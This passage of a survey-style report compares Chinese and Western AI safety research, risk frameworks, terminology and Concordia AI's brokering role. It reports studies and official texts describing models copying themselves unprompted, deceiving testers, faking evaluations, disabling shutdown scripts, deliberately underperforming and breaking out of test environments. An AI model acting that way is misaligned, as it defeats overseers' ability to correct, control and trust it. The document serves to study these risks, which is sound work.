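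Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent, so the experiment is weak evidence that Qwen is better at copying itself than Llama. The small number of trials matters less for the Beijing line, which forbids an ability, because a single genuine success is enough to show one. The instruction to self-copy is a bigger problem for the paper's title, because a model that copies itself when a researcher tells it to has acted without human assistance but arguably with human approval.

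Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested whether models would start copying themselves unprompted in realistic scenarios involving either a sudden surge in workload or a cut in the model's computing resources. They divided the behaviour into four stages, from recognising that action was needed to checking that the new copy had achieved its purpose. In the study, which Concordia AI summarises, more than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Western evaluators also distinguish a model's propensity to do something, which this study measured, from its ability to do it, which the Fudan group had measured.

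### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's thresholds

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory both builds and tests models. In July 2025, it published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, along with test results that build on international practice, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, found that at least three government-backed institutes were already publishing tests for frontier risks that year.

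Under the framework, a developer identifies risks, sets thresholds for them, reduces them and decides who is responsible. Each risk has two thresholds, a yellow line and a red line. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, the developer may release a model with routine monitoring. Above the yellow line, it must strengthen the safeguards and restrict the release. Above the red line, it must suspend development, release or both.

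The laboratory tested Chinese and American models in seven areas and placed none in the red zone:

| Risk area | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
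| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given in the summary of results |

(Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer.) All of these models are now old, and the IDAIS signatories' warnings about cyberattacks in April 2026 suggest that at least the first row would look different today.

Seven months after the Fudan group announced that models had crossed the red line on self-replication, a laboratory in Shanghai found that most models were well below even the lower, yellow line. Chinese researchers evidently do not share one official view of the danger. No one, in China or elsewhere, has settled what the red line on self-replication is.

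Western companies' frameworks have a similar structure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests meant to trigger before a model becomes dangerous, much like a yellow line. The frameworks differ more in which risks they cover. OpenAI's revision stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and moved self-replication to a list of topics for further research. The Shanghai researchers tested both, and persuasion was the area where they found most models over the yellow line.

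A more important difference is that OpenAI's framework governs the company's own releases, at least on paper, while the Shanghai laboratory mostly tested other organisations' models after release. Alibaba and DeepSeek do not have to act on a yellow result.

The framework's causal model uses nearly the same variables as that of the International AI Safety Report. The Shanghai researchers analyse each risk by the deployment environment, the source of the threat (such as a hostile user or the system's own tendencies) and the capability that makes the harm possible. In the Report, loss of control requires an ability, a tendency and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Concordia AI helped write the Shanghai framework, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia was a writer of the Report, which may partly explain the similarity.

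### Does influence run both ways?

Chinese researchers have built on Western ideas about AI safety. Researchers at Alibaba combined two proposals from OpenAI: having AI systems debate each other so that a judge can spot errors, and using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that they found a debate between strong models helped the weak one supervise better. The same issue covers a study by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu on how people could oversee an AI more capable than themselves. The study tested whether people find it easier to judge a critique of the AI's answer than the answer itself, and easier still to judge a critique of that critique. The experiments supported this for people, but existing models were poor at criticising their own work in this way.

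Chinese researchers also use Western tests. A team from Peking University and Tsinghua developed a way to erase hazardous knowledge from a model and measured the result partly with WMDP, a set of questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI that serves as a proxy for such knowledge. When Tsinghua's College of AI launched a safety hub in July 2026, the slides showed the logos of Apollo Research, METR, Redwood Research and other Western groups as earlier work and inspiration, according to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Speakers named research centres in Berkeley and London as models to follow. One large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads American discussion of AI safety every day and reports on it. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, found no English-language coverage of the Tsinghua launch.

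Examples of Chinese work being used abroad are harder to find, but there are some. The Peking University group released two collections of questions and answers with safety labels, BeaverTails and the data behind Safe RLHF. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used test sets from both to compare WildGuard, its tool for detecting harmful requests and answers, with competing tools. The American researchers therefore relied on Chinese judgements of what counts as a harmful answer, at least for evaluation. The second Singapore Consensus also cites Fudan's "evaluation faking" paper, although Chinese contributors helped to write the Consensus.

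Other apparent examples are weaker. The Center for AI Safety listed a ByteDance paper on making models forget harmful material among the best safety papers of 2023, but ByteDance's researchers on this subject were in the United States. Western researchers often experiment on Alibaba's Qwen models because they are free to download and easy to modify, which makes these researchers dependent on Chinese engineering rather than Chinese ideas about safety.

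Citation data could show how lopsided the exchange between Chinese and Western researchers is, but the available figures do not separate citations by Westerners from citations by other Chinese authors. In ETO's newer edition, China and the United States each have a larger share of the most-cited tenth of safety articles than of all safety articles, and the difference is only slightly greater for the United States. A useful study would compare the Chinese share of references in Western safety papers with the Chinese share of all safety papers. For example, if Chinese authors wrote 12 per cent of the papers and received 4 per cent of those references, Western researchers would be citing them a third as often as one would expect from their share of the papers.

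Much of the resemblance between the two literatures could come from common reading. In Shanghai, Labenz saw a slide about isolating a model's hazardous abilities in particular components so that a developer could switch them off. The idea closely resembled a method that the company AE Studio had developed with Anthropic and published that same month, and the podcast's notes present it as an independent discovery. But the American method builds on a public paper from 2024, which the Chinese team could have read too. The Fudan paper on evaluation faking and a paper by Western researchers on models that know when someone is testing them appeared within days of each other in May 2025, too close together for either to have copied the other. Both groups had probably noticed the same problem in the same new models after reading many of the same papers.

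Common reading cannot explain everything, though. The Fudan group took its question from Western developers but reached an answer that contradicted theirs. The Peking University group offered a reason for a weakness that others had only demonstrated. A team at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Andrew Yao holds leading posts, put 12 models through 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as wars. It found that models with stronger reasoning often behaved more dangerously and were more prone to deceive. People who merely repeated a foreign literature would not have produced these results. In any case, Haas expected communities to spread through journals, so learning from the same papers is one way people become members.

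Shared tests are evidence of shared notions of validity, one element of Haas's definition. If a researcher in Shanghai and another in London would both change their minds about a model after seeing the same result, they share a standard of evidence, whatever they think of each other's governments. The dispute over self-replication supports the case for a shared standard, since the two sides disagree about which steps a test should include and can settle that by running a better test. The experiments also suggest some shared causal beliefs, because few people would spend months measuring deception in AI systems if they thought it impossible.

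Technical results from Chinese institutions are weak evidence of a common policy enterprise. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted loss of control as a possible result of very advanced AI, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. Someone could accept every result from Fudan and still agree with that ranking. Tests can also reflect local values. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark tests models for Chinese values such as harmony as well as for harmlessness, and a developer in California would have little reason to use the part on Chinese values.

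### What Chinese companies do not publish

The research above comes mainly from universities and state-backed institutes, while private companies build most of China's leading models. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked at 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of them had a published safety result that could be matched to the specific model, and that nine of those 31 had one by the day of release. Another 813 had no safety disclosure of any kind, and the remaining 13 had some disclosure but no result that could be matched to the model.

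These figures probably make the companies look worse than they are. The count goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests, and the companies may have run tests that they kept private. Without the same count for American companies, nobody can say how large the gap is. A count by company also gives a kinder picture. The Cognitive Revolution has five of ten Chinese companies publishing some safety evaluations, which is compatible with the SemiAnalysis figure if each company reports on only a few models. Alibaba, for example, has published an account of its alignment work, its red-teaming and its tools for screening content, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* covers. The gap in safeguards is real even so. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI found Chinese models easier to talk into harmful answers than Google's or xAI's, and those easier than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. (Anthropic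 sponsors the podcast that relays this ranking.)

Chinese companies have not fully kept their public safety commitments. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, three of them joined Western developers in promising to define severe risks and publish how they would manage them. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese signatories had done so by October 2025, and Labenz still found no published frameworks in July 2026. Compliance among signatories from other countries was also uneven. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed separate domestic commitments to fund safety teams, test their models and be more open. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, asked them for details of their implementation and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. DeepSeek was not among the signatories of the second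 round of commitments in July 2025.

CAICT's own tests don't yet fill the gap. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark in February 2026. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the risks on the new list, and it has usually published results without naming the models. Its published results in 2025 covered only invented facts and the security of coding models.

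Labenz's best guess is that the companies are silent because both they and the government see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. Chinese rules also apply mainly to services, such as public chatbots, and much less to the underlying models. A company that follows them therefore has good reason to test whether its chatbot produces forbidden content, but less reason to find out what a stranger could do with the model after downloading it and removing the safeguards. Many Western researchers consider this the most worrying question about open-weight releases.

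Some companies may be changing their approach to safety. The autumn 2026 issues of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* cover a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's work against reward hacking in AI agents, and a staged release of GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai. Most of this came too late to be included in the SemiAnalysis count.

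## What "AI safety" means in Chinese and in English

Chinese officials require companies to test their chatbots for forbidden content, and they call this *anquan* (安全) testing. Chinese scientists use the same word for research on models that deceive their testers or copy themselves. In English, *anquan* can be translated as either "safety", which usually means protection from accidents, or "security", which means protection from attackers. Chinese and English speakers may therefore accept the same phrase without noticing that they disagree, or may seem to disagree only because of a clumsy translation.

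### One word for safety and security

The cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates *anquan* as "safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the full name of TC260, the standards committee that published the document. The July 2025 commitments of Chinese AI companies use *anquan* once in their Chinese title, but the English title, which NetEase reproduces, has "Security and Safety". Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI for the newsletter ChinAI, writes "safety/security".

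Officials use *anquan* for much more than accidents and attacks. TC260's framework lists AI *anquan* risks that might also appear on a Western list, such as invented facts, biased training data and hijacked AI agents. It also lists answers that contain illegal information, and the risk that "certain countries" will use export controls to cut off the supply of chips. The framework does not name the United States, but this obviously refers to American chip controls. Official usage therefore treats those controls as an AI safety risk, even when an American supports them in the name of AI safety.

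The scientists at Fudan and Peking University who study self-replication and alignment publish in English and use "safety" much as Western researchers do. Whatever they think of export controls, they have little reason to count them as a safety problem.

### What a Chinese model can fail for

The official meaning of *anquan* is clearest in the test that a model has to pass. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, released in March 2025. The standards list 31 main *anquan* risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity, promoting extremism and endangering national security. Developers must write at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least once a month.

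A set of sample questions shows what these categories could mean in practice. A body that helped draft the standards also helped write the questions, which were sold as a supplement and are not themselves rules. To do well on them, a model has to treat Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity and human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. The China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and praised the government's efforts, while Alibaba's Qwen named some but also praised the government's work.

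In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge whose English version promised tests to ensure "AI safety and security." Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read it as showing a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards. The China Media Project replies that ten of the signatories had contributed to the CAC standards, and that the pledge probably uses the words in the same political sense as the standards do.

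That inference goes a little too far. Helping to write rules that it will have to obey doesn't show everything a company means by safety. CAICT, the government think tank that followed up on the pledge, also pointed the companies to Western frameworks. The signatories probably meant both things. The same may be true of some scientists, since two people who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer also contributed to the standards.

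Two readers could agree with the same sentence in TC260's 2026 framework and mean different things. Translated literally, it calls for holding the *anquan* bottom line and acting promptly on risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national *anquan*, and the survival and development of humanity. An English translator would probably write "safety" for the first *anquan* and "security" for the second. A researcher in California who worries about losing control of AI could endorse the sentence because it mentions humanity's survival, while an official in Beijing could cite its reference to national *anquan* to justify stopping a chatbot from discussing Taiwan.

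### The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary

One way to deal with this problem is to write down what each side means. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. The dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Two private foundations have paid for the meetings, which take place quietly in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The participants agree, for example, that people, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

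They also found that they needed a glossary to be sure of each other's meaning. At a meeting in Munich in February 2024, the teams compared their first six terms. Each side set out how its own government's agencies defined a term, and the teams then looked at the differences. They did not try to negotiate a common definition, which might have been so vague that both sides could accept it and go on meaning different things.

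Each team published its own list in 2024, and a year later they exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and defined nine of them, as Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records. The table shortens three pairs of definitions from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025):

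| Term | American team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it | "Unacceptable" if it is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human prediction; "acceptable" if it stays under human control and follows the laws of war |
| Transparency | How much information people can get about an AI system | People can understand, explain and trust what a system does, but without harm to national interests |
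| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee a system, for instance because it is misaligned or can deceive them | A system does not work towards the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

If a drone picks its own targets but its operator can call it back, it is an autonomous weapon under the American definition but cannot be "unacceptable" under the Chinese one, because someone can stop it. If the two governments agreed to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons without defining the term, the American side might think it had given up a whole class of weapons, while the Chinese side might think it had given up almost nothing. The transparency definitions differ less, but the Chinese one has an exception that a government could use to withhold nearly anything.

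In its update of 20 January 2026, Brookings added a single term. It was almost certainly "loss of control", because Tsinghua CISS posted a study of that term the same day. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote in the study that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI. Li built one from the ordinary meaning of "control" and from TC260's 2025 framework.

The Chinese definition is broader than the American one. Meeting either half of the definition is enough, so a system that pursues the wrong goal counts as out of control even if its operator could switch it off immediately. Li also includes a case in which terrorists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In that case the knowledge is out of control, while the AI may be doing exactly what its user asks. The International AI Safety Report would call this malicious use. Two delegations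 could therefore agree to prioritise loss of control when one wants to study deceptive models and the other wants to keep instructions for making weapons out of training data.

Li also proposed borrowing two tests from international law for whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its operations, but "effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. A company might meet the first test for an AI agent by setting its tasks and supervising its work in general, but would meet the second only if it had instructed the agent to perform the act in question. The American definition makes no such distinction, which would help decide who is responsible when an agent does damage.

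Most of the people in this dialogue are national security experts, so the glossary is weak evidence of how AI scientists use these words. Even in English, the two professions use "existential risk" differently. The American team counts an event as an existential risk if it would permanently harm a fifth of the world's population or make half the world's infrastructure unusable, while AI safety researchers usually mean extinction or something close to it.

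### Comparing policy documents

Governments and companies also show what worries them through what they regulate and test. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. It leaves out international declarations to focus on what each side told readers at home.

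Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and tagged 430 passages, using an adapted set of categories from Georgetown University. Two authors then independently rated the overlap on each subject and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there were also key differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different views.

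| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting different groups |
| Moderate | Bias; lack of robustness; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

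The strong agreement is mostly on uncontroversial subjects, such as reliability. The ratings also depend on judgement, and Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how often the two raters agreed before discussing them. Transparency gets a strong rating because both countries want users to have information about AI systems, but the Tsinghua glossary's exception for national interests suggests that they would agree less about sensitive information.

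The moderate rating for dangerous capabilities covers several different results. Both countries' documents mention chemical weapons and malicious software. The Americans worried more about persuasion and about models that copy themselves or evade human control. Even when both countries tested for the same danger, they could mean different things by it. CAICT tested models on hazardous chemicals under "content security", a heading it also used for gambling and pornography. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the question was whether a model would make a weapon easier to build than it already was with the internet. A model that gave a useless recipe for nerve gas could fail a test like CAICT's but pass one based on the order.

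Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024. Five months later, China published its first framework with a loss-of-control scenario, which brought its government closer to the worries of Western safety researchers. The American government moved away from those worries for a time. Of the 189 American passages in the study, 161 came from executive-branch documents, many from Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded. Trump's officials at first avoided the word "safety" altogether. None of the documents is a scientific paper on AI safety, so the study cannot show whether the two countries' researchers disagree as much as their governments do.

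### Western essays in Chinese media

Western arguments about advanced AI reach many Chinese readers directly. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four essays that expect superintelligence within a few years:

- *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for a huge American project to keep the lead.
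- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states could deter each other from building superintelligence.
- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines a race between the United States and China.
- *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, surveys the dangers of powerful AI and possible defences.

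Of the 61 sources, 85 per cent took no position on the essay they discussed. Only 43 per cent mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. Among sources on Amodei's essay, 18 per cent mentioned it. The financial news service Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities". According to AI Frontiers, editors probably made these cuts themselves, since the originals are freely available in China and some articles did discuss the rivalry.

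The cuts left most of the technical argument intact. A reader of the Chinese versions could learn why an AI system might escape control without learning that some of the people making the argument also want to deny China advanced chips. In Haas's terms, the Chinese versions kept the causal beliefs but omitted part of the policy programme. A Chinese reader convinced by the argument might therefore be surprised by what its authors want governments to do.

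AI Frontiers estimates that coverage of *AI 2027* and of Amodei's essay each had more than a million readers in total. These numbers are poor evidence of what readers believe. A view shows only that someone opened a page, and a neutral summary doesn't show what even its writer thinks. The professor who spoke to Nathan Labenz had evidently heard of *AI 2027* but dismissed it. Some readers came for other reasons, since a second wave of articles about Aschenbrenner followed news of his hedge fund's returns. View counts also don't separate AI researchers from everyone else. A survey in which researchers in both countries ranked the same risks would be much better evidence.

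### How serious is loss of control?

CAICT ranked loss of control low in a November 2025 report because it ranks risks by likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved, as well as by severity. Loss of control scored very high on severity but low on the other two, so CAICT rated it "medium-low". It rated leaks of personal data from chatbots higher, at "medium", because although less serious, they are already common. Concordia AI reports that CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

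Many Western experts would accept CAICT's estimate of the likelihood, and some would put it lower. The dispute is over how to act on that estimate. If a defence takes ten years to develop, waiting until the danger is likely means starting too late, so a method that gives low priority to unlikely and immature risks will tend to postpone the work that takes longest. CAICT's tests have also shifted away from such risks. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered models' "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI, but its 2025 results left these subjects out.

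Other Chinese experts give the risk more weight. Zeng Yi led a report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The report called for international emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and withdrawing models. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the central government should have the legal power to halt the development of systems that might threaten human survival, citing leading AI scientists' warnings. Zhou's argument turned a scientific belief into a policy proposal inside China, much as Haas would expect.

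Some policy scholars distrust the vocabulary. Dong Ting of Tsinghua CISS treats "existential risk" as an American term that presents Silicon Valley companies as both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it, and associates China with the phrase "AI safety is a global public good". Dong, a scholar of international relations, sees these as competing national slogans, but scientists from both countries had already put them together in one text, the 2023 Oxford statement.

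### China's framework from 2024 to 2026

Chinese officials have warned about loss of control in increasingly direct language. The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, said that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with people for control. The second, a year later, added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and introduced a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory welcomed the change in a commentary on the CAC's website. According to China Daily, Wang thought the new version went beyond familiar subjects such as "harmful content" to humanity's long-term survival. Wang is a researcher but was explaining an official text on an official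 website, so it is hard to tell whether this usage comes from researchers or the government.

The third version, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026, treats part of the danger as already present. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, and that people should watch whether they will lose control of its speed and direction. A box describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse on tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. The document classes this behaviour, along with invented facts, as a defect of existing models. It also calls for research into shared international rules on catastrophic AI risks.

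This change brings officials' description of the evidence closer to what safety researchers in both countries have been reporting, but policy has changed less. The framework is guidance, not law, and it makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority". The older meanings of *anquan* also remain. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found the new concerns in the second version alongside the Party's usual focus on information content, and illegal answers are still a concern in the third. The day before the third version's release, the minister of state security called for stronger AI *anquan* because American models might be used against China's infrastructure.

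The Party's leadership has since gone further in words. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view. The article did not call for slowing down, and the Chinese scientists who signed the IDAIS statements have asked for more than it did.

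## Concordia AI as an intermediary

Most Western AI safety researchers cannot read Chinese, so they usually learn about safety work in China from people who write about it in English, often staff at Concordia AI. The organisation counts China's safety papers, helped write the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, and employs the only writer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report who worked at a Chinese institution. If so many links pass through one organisation, the network may be more fragile than its many joint projects suggest.

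### A Beijing business with Oxford connections

Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI, which Yaqi Li's essay in China Focus describes as a "Beijing-registered social enterprise". Tse was previously an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford. Fynn Heide, who co-founded the Safe AI Forum, came from the same group, and other former members work at Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. Concordia's staff also meet Western colleagues through their work. Kwan Yee Ng, for example, wrote for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* alongside Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment.

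A business avoids some of the rules that Chinese law imposes on charities. According to EconoTimes, a foreign non-profit funding a temporary project in China has to send the money through a Chinese partner's bank account. Since 2023, the Charity Law has also stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. A company can sell its services instead, but it needs customers who will pay for safety work.

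Figures for Concordia's income are not readily available, so outsiders can't tell how much comes from Chinese clients, foreign foundations or anyone else. If Concordia depended on Chinese AI companies for money, it would have a reason to go easy on them. It would also have a reason to find Chinese scientists who worry about loss of control if it depended on Western donors who share that worry.

### Carrying ideas in both directions

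Concordia publishes an English newsletter, which reached its 31st numbered issue in October 2026, and an annual report on the state of AI safety in China. Much of this work covers institutions that few foreigners follow. In one issue, for instance, Concordia reported that the standards committee TC260 had set up a working group dedicated to AI safety. Tse also addresses Western audiences directly. *Chinese AI*, Cognitive Revolution's notes to an interview with Tse, lists a Time article by Tse called "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S."

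In the other direction, Concordia brings Western speakers to China and posts Chinese-language summaries on the messaging service WeChat. The Shanghai framework probably had more influence than either, because it put yellow and red lines much like those of Western companies into a document from a state-backed laboratory.

Sometimes the same idea travels from the West to China and back. Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists who advised the Chinese government on AI, wrote an article with colleagues that summarised approaches to alignment from *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In February 2022 a Concordia analyst cited the article in a talk to Western researchers as a sign of growing Chinese interest in safety. The article did show such interest, but the listeners were partly hearing Bostrom's ideas.

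Concordia also works with Western institutions. In March 2025 it published a report with Carnegie and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative on whether AI safety is a global public good. That July it ran a workshop in Shanghai with both, another Oxford group and two Tsinghua institutes on how countries could warn each other of an AI emergency. According to Concordia AI, the participants agreed not to reveal who had said what, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone changed their mind.

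### The July 2026 forum

Each July, Shanghai hosts the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. Concordia AI has held a safety forum there since at least 2024, and Li writes that Concordia was the conference's official adviser on AI governance in 2025. The forum's subjects have become more specific. Concordia AI reports that Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, Gao Wen and others discussed safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation at the 2024 forum. In 2026 the organisers called it the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum ("agentic" refers to AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own), and Concordia AI lists its subjects as open-weight models, recursive self-improvement and global governance.

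It also names five speakers. Bengio came from Montreal. Alondra Nelson had led the White House science office under President Biden, and Amandeep Singh Gill is the United Nations' envoy for digital technology. The two Chinese speakers were Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua.

The speakers' records show that their views or interests diverge on open weights. In April, Bengio had signed the London statement, which asked governments to delay the release of the most dangerous models, while Zhou's laboratory publishes open-weight models. The Chinese government's position was unsettled. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that it was considering tighter export controls on advanced models, while the heads of Chinese AI companies told a visiting American analyst that nobody was pressing them to stop releasing weights. By late October there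 were new controls, which Concordia described in its newsletter as "not the end of open weight".

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build even better ones. The subject had already come up at the 2025 conference, where Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Party's Politburo on AI that April, warned that a system in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people could predict or control. Bengio has long held a similar view, so the speakers probably disagreed with each other about this less than they disagreed with Chinese companies. None of the five speakers represented a Chinese company.

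The difficulty on governance was which institution should lead. The day before the conference, 29 countries had founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai and no major Western democracy among its members. Gill works for the United Nations, which had held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva less than two weeks earlier.

Concordia published its English takeaways on 11 August. A researcher in London who hadn't been in Shanghai could then learn what Zhou thought, but only from the remarks Concordia had chosen and translated.

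### The risk monitoring platform

Concordia also tests models itself. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began with a report on the third quarter of 2025, which covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia posted *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* on LessWrong, a web forum popular with Western safety researchers. The post describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

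In each of four areas, Concordia gives a model a Capability Score, based on tests of what it can do, and a Safety Score, based on tests such as whether it refuses harmful requests. A Risk Index combines the two, so a capable model with weak safeguards does worst. Concordia also identifies the models with the most dangerous combinations of scores, meaning those for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 on capability and 40 on safety, B scores 70 and 60, and C scores 60 and 30. B is excluded because A is both more capable and less safe. C is included along with A because, although it is less capable than A, it is also less safe. Most of the models Concordia identified were reasoning models, which had become more capable without becoming safer.

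| Area | Rise in the highest Risk Index over a year | One of the test results behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% | The best score on a set of hacking challenges rose from 25 to 40 |
| Biological risks | 38% | Four models beat human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures |
| Chemical risks | 17% | Only 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful questions |
| Loss of control | 50% | Only four models scored above 80 on a test of honesty |

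OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in the first three areas. Tencent's Hunyuan had a steep rise in its biological risk index, and xAI's Grok had one in its loss of control index.

The loss-of-control figure is the hardest to interpret. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning, since a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. But honesty concerns only a system's tendencies, which are one of the three conditions for loss of control in the International AI Safety Report. A model that lies about trivial matters would do badly on the test but pose little risk of loss of control.

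Concordia also found that open-weight and proprietary models were about equally safe, except in biology. This finding applies only to models as their developers release them. Retraining can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a score based on refusals is a poor predictor of what the model will do for someone determined to misuse it.

In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse had been improving in the first quarter of the year, but safety against loss of control had stalled. In August it announced that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The rise in the indices was far larger than the 17 to 50 per cent change in the first report. However, Concordia had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and new tests or a new formula can change an index even when the models stay the same.

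No regulator or AI company in China or the West is known to have based a decision on these indices. Chinese companies already have an official tester in CAICT, the government think tank, which invites them to register their models and then issues certificates, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes. A CAICT certificate is more useful to a company than a poor grade from Concordia. The platform is better evidence of shared standards than of influence, because a Beijing organisation is judging Chinese and American models by tests that Western researchers already accept. One of its cyberattack tests comes from the American question set WMDP and another from Stanford.

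### When links pass through one organisation

In a simple example of how an intermediary helps a network, four researchers in Beijing all know each other, as do four in London, but nobody in either group knows anyone in the other. Mei, the intermediary, knows all eight, so she can introduce any of the 16 possible pairs of one Beijing and one London researcher. She also knows which people would get on and can explain each side's vocabulary to the other.

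If Mei changes careers, all 16 pairs lose touch. But if one researcher in Beijing has already made friends with one in London, every pair can still reach each other, although a message may have to pass through two people instead of one. An intermediary who introduces people well therefore gradually becomes less necessary.

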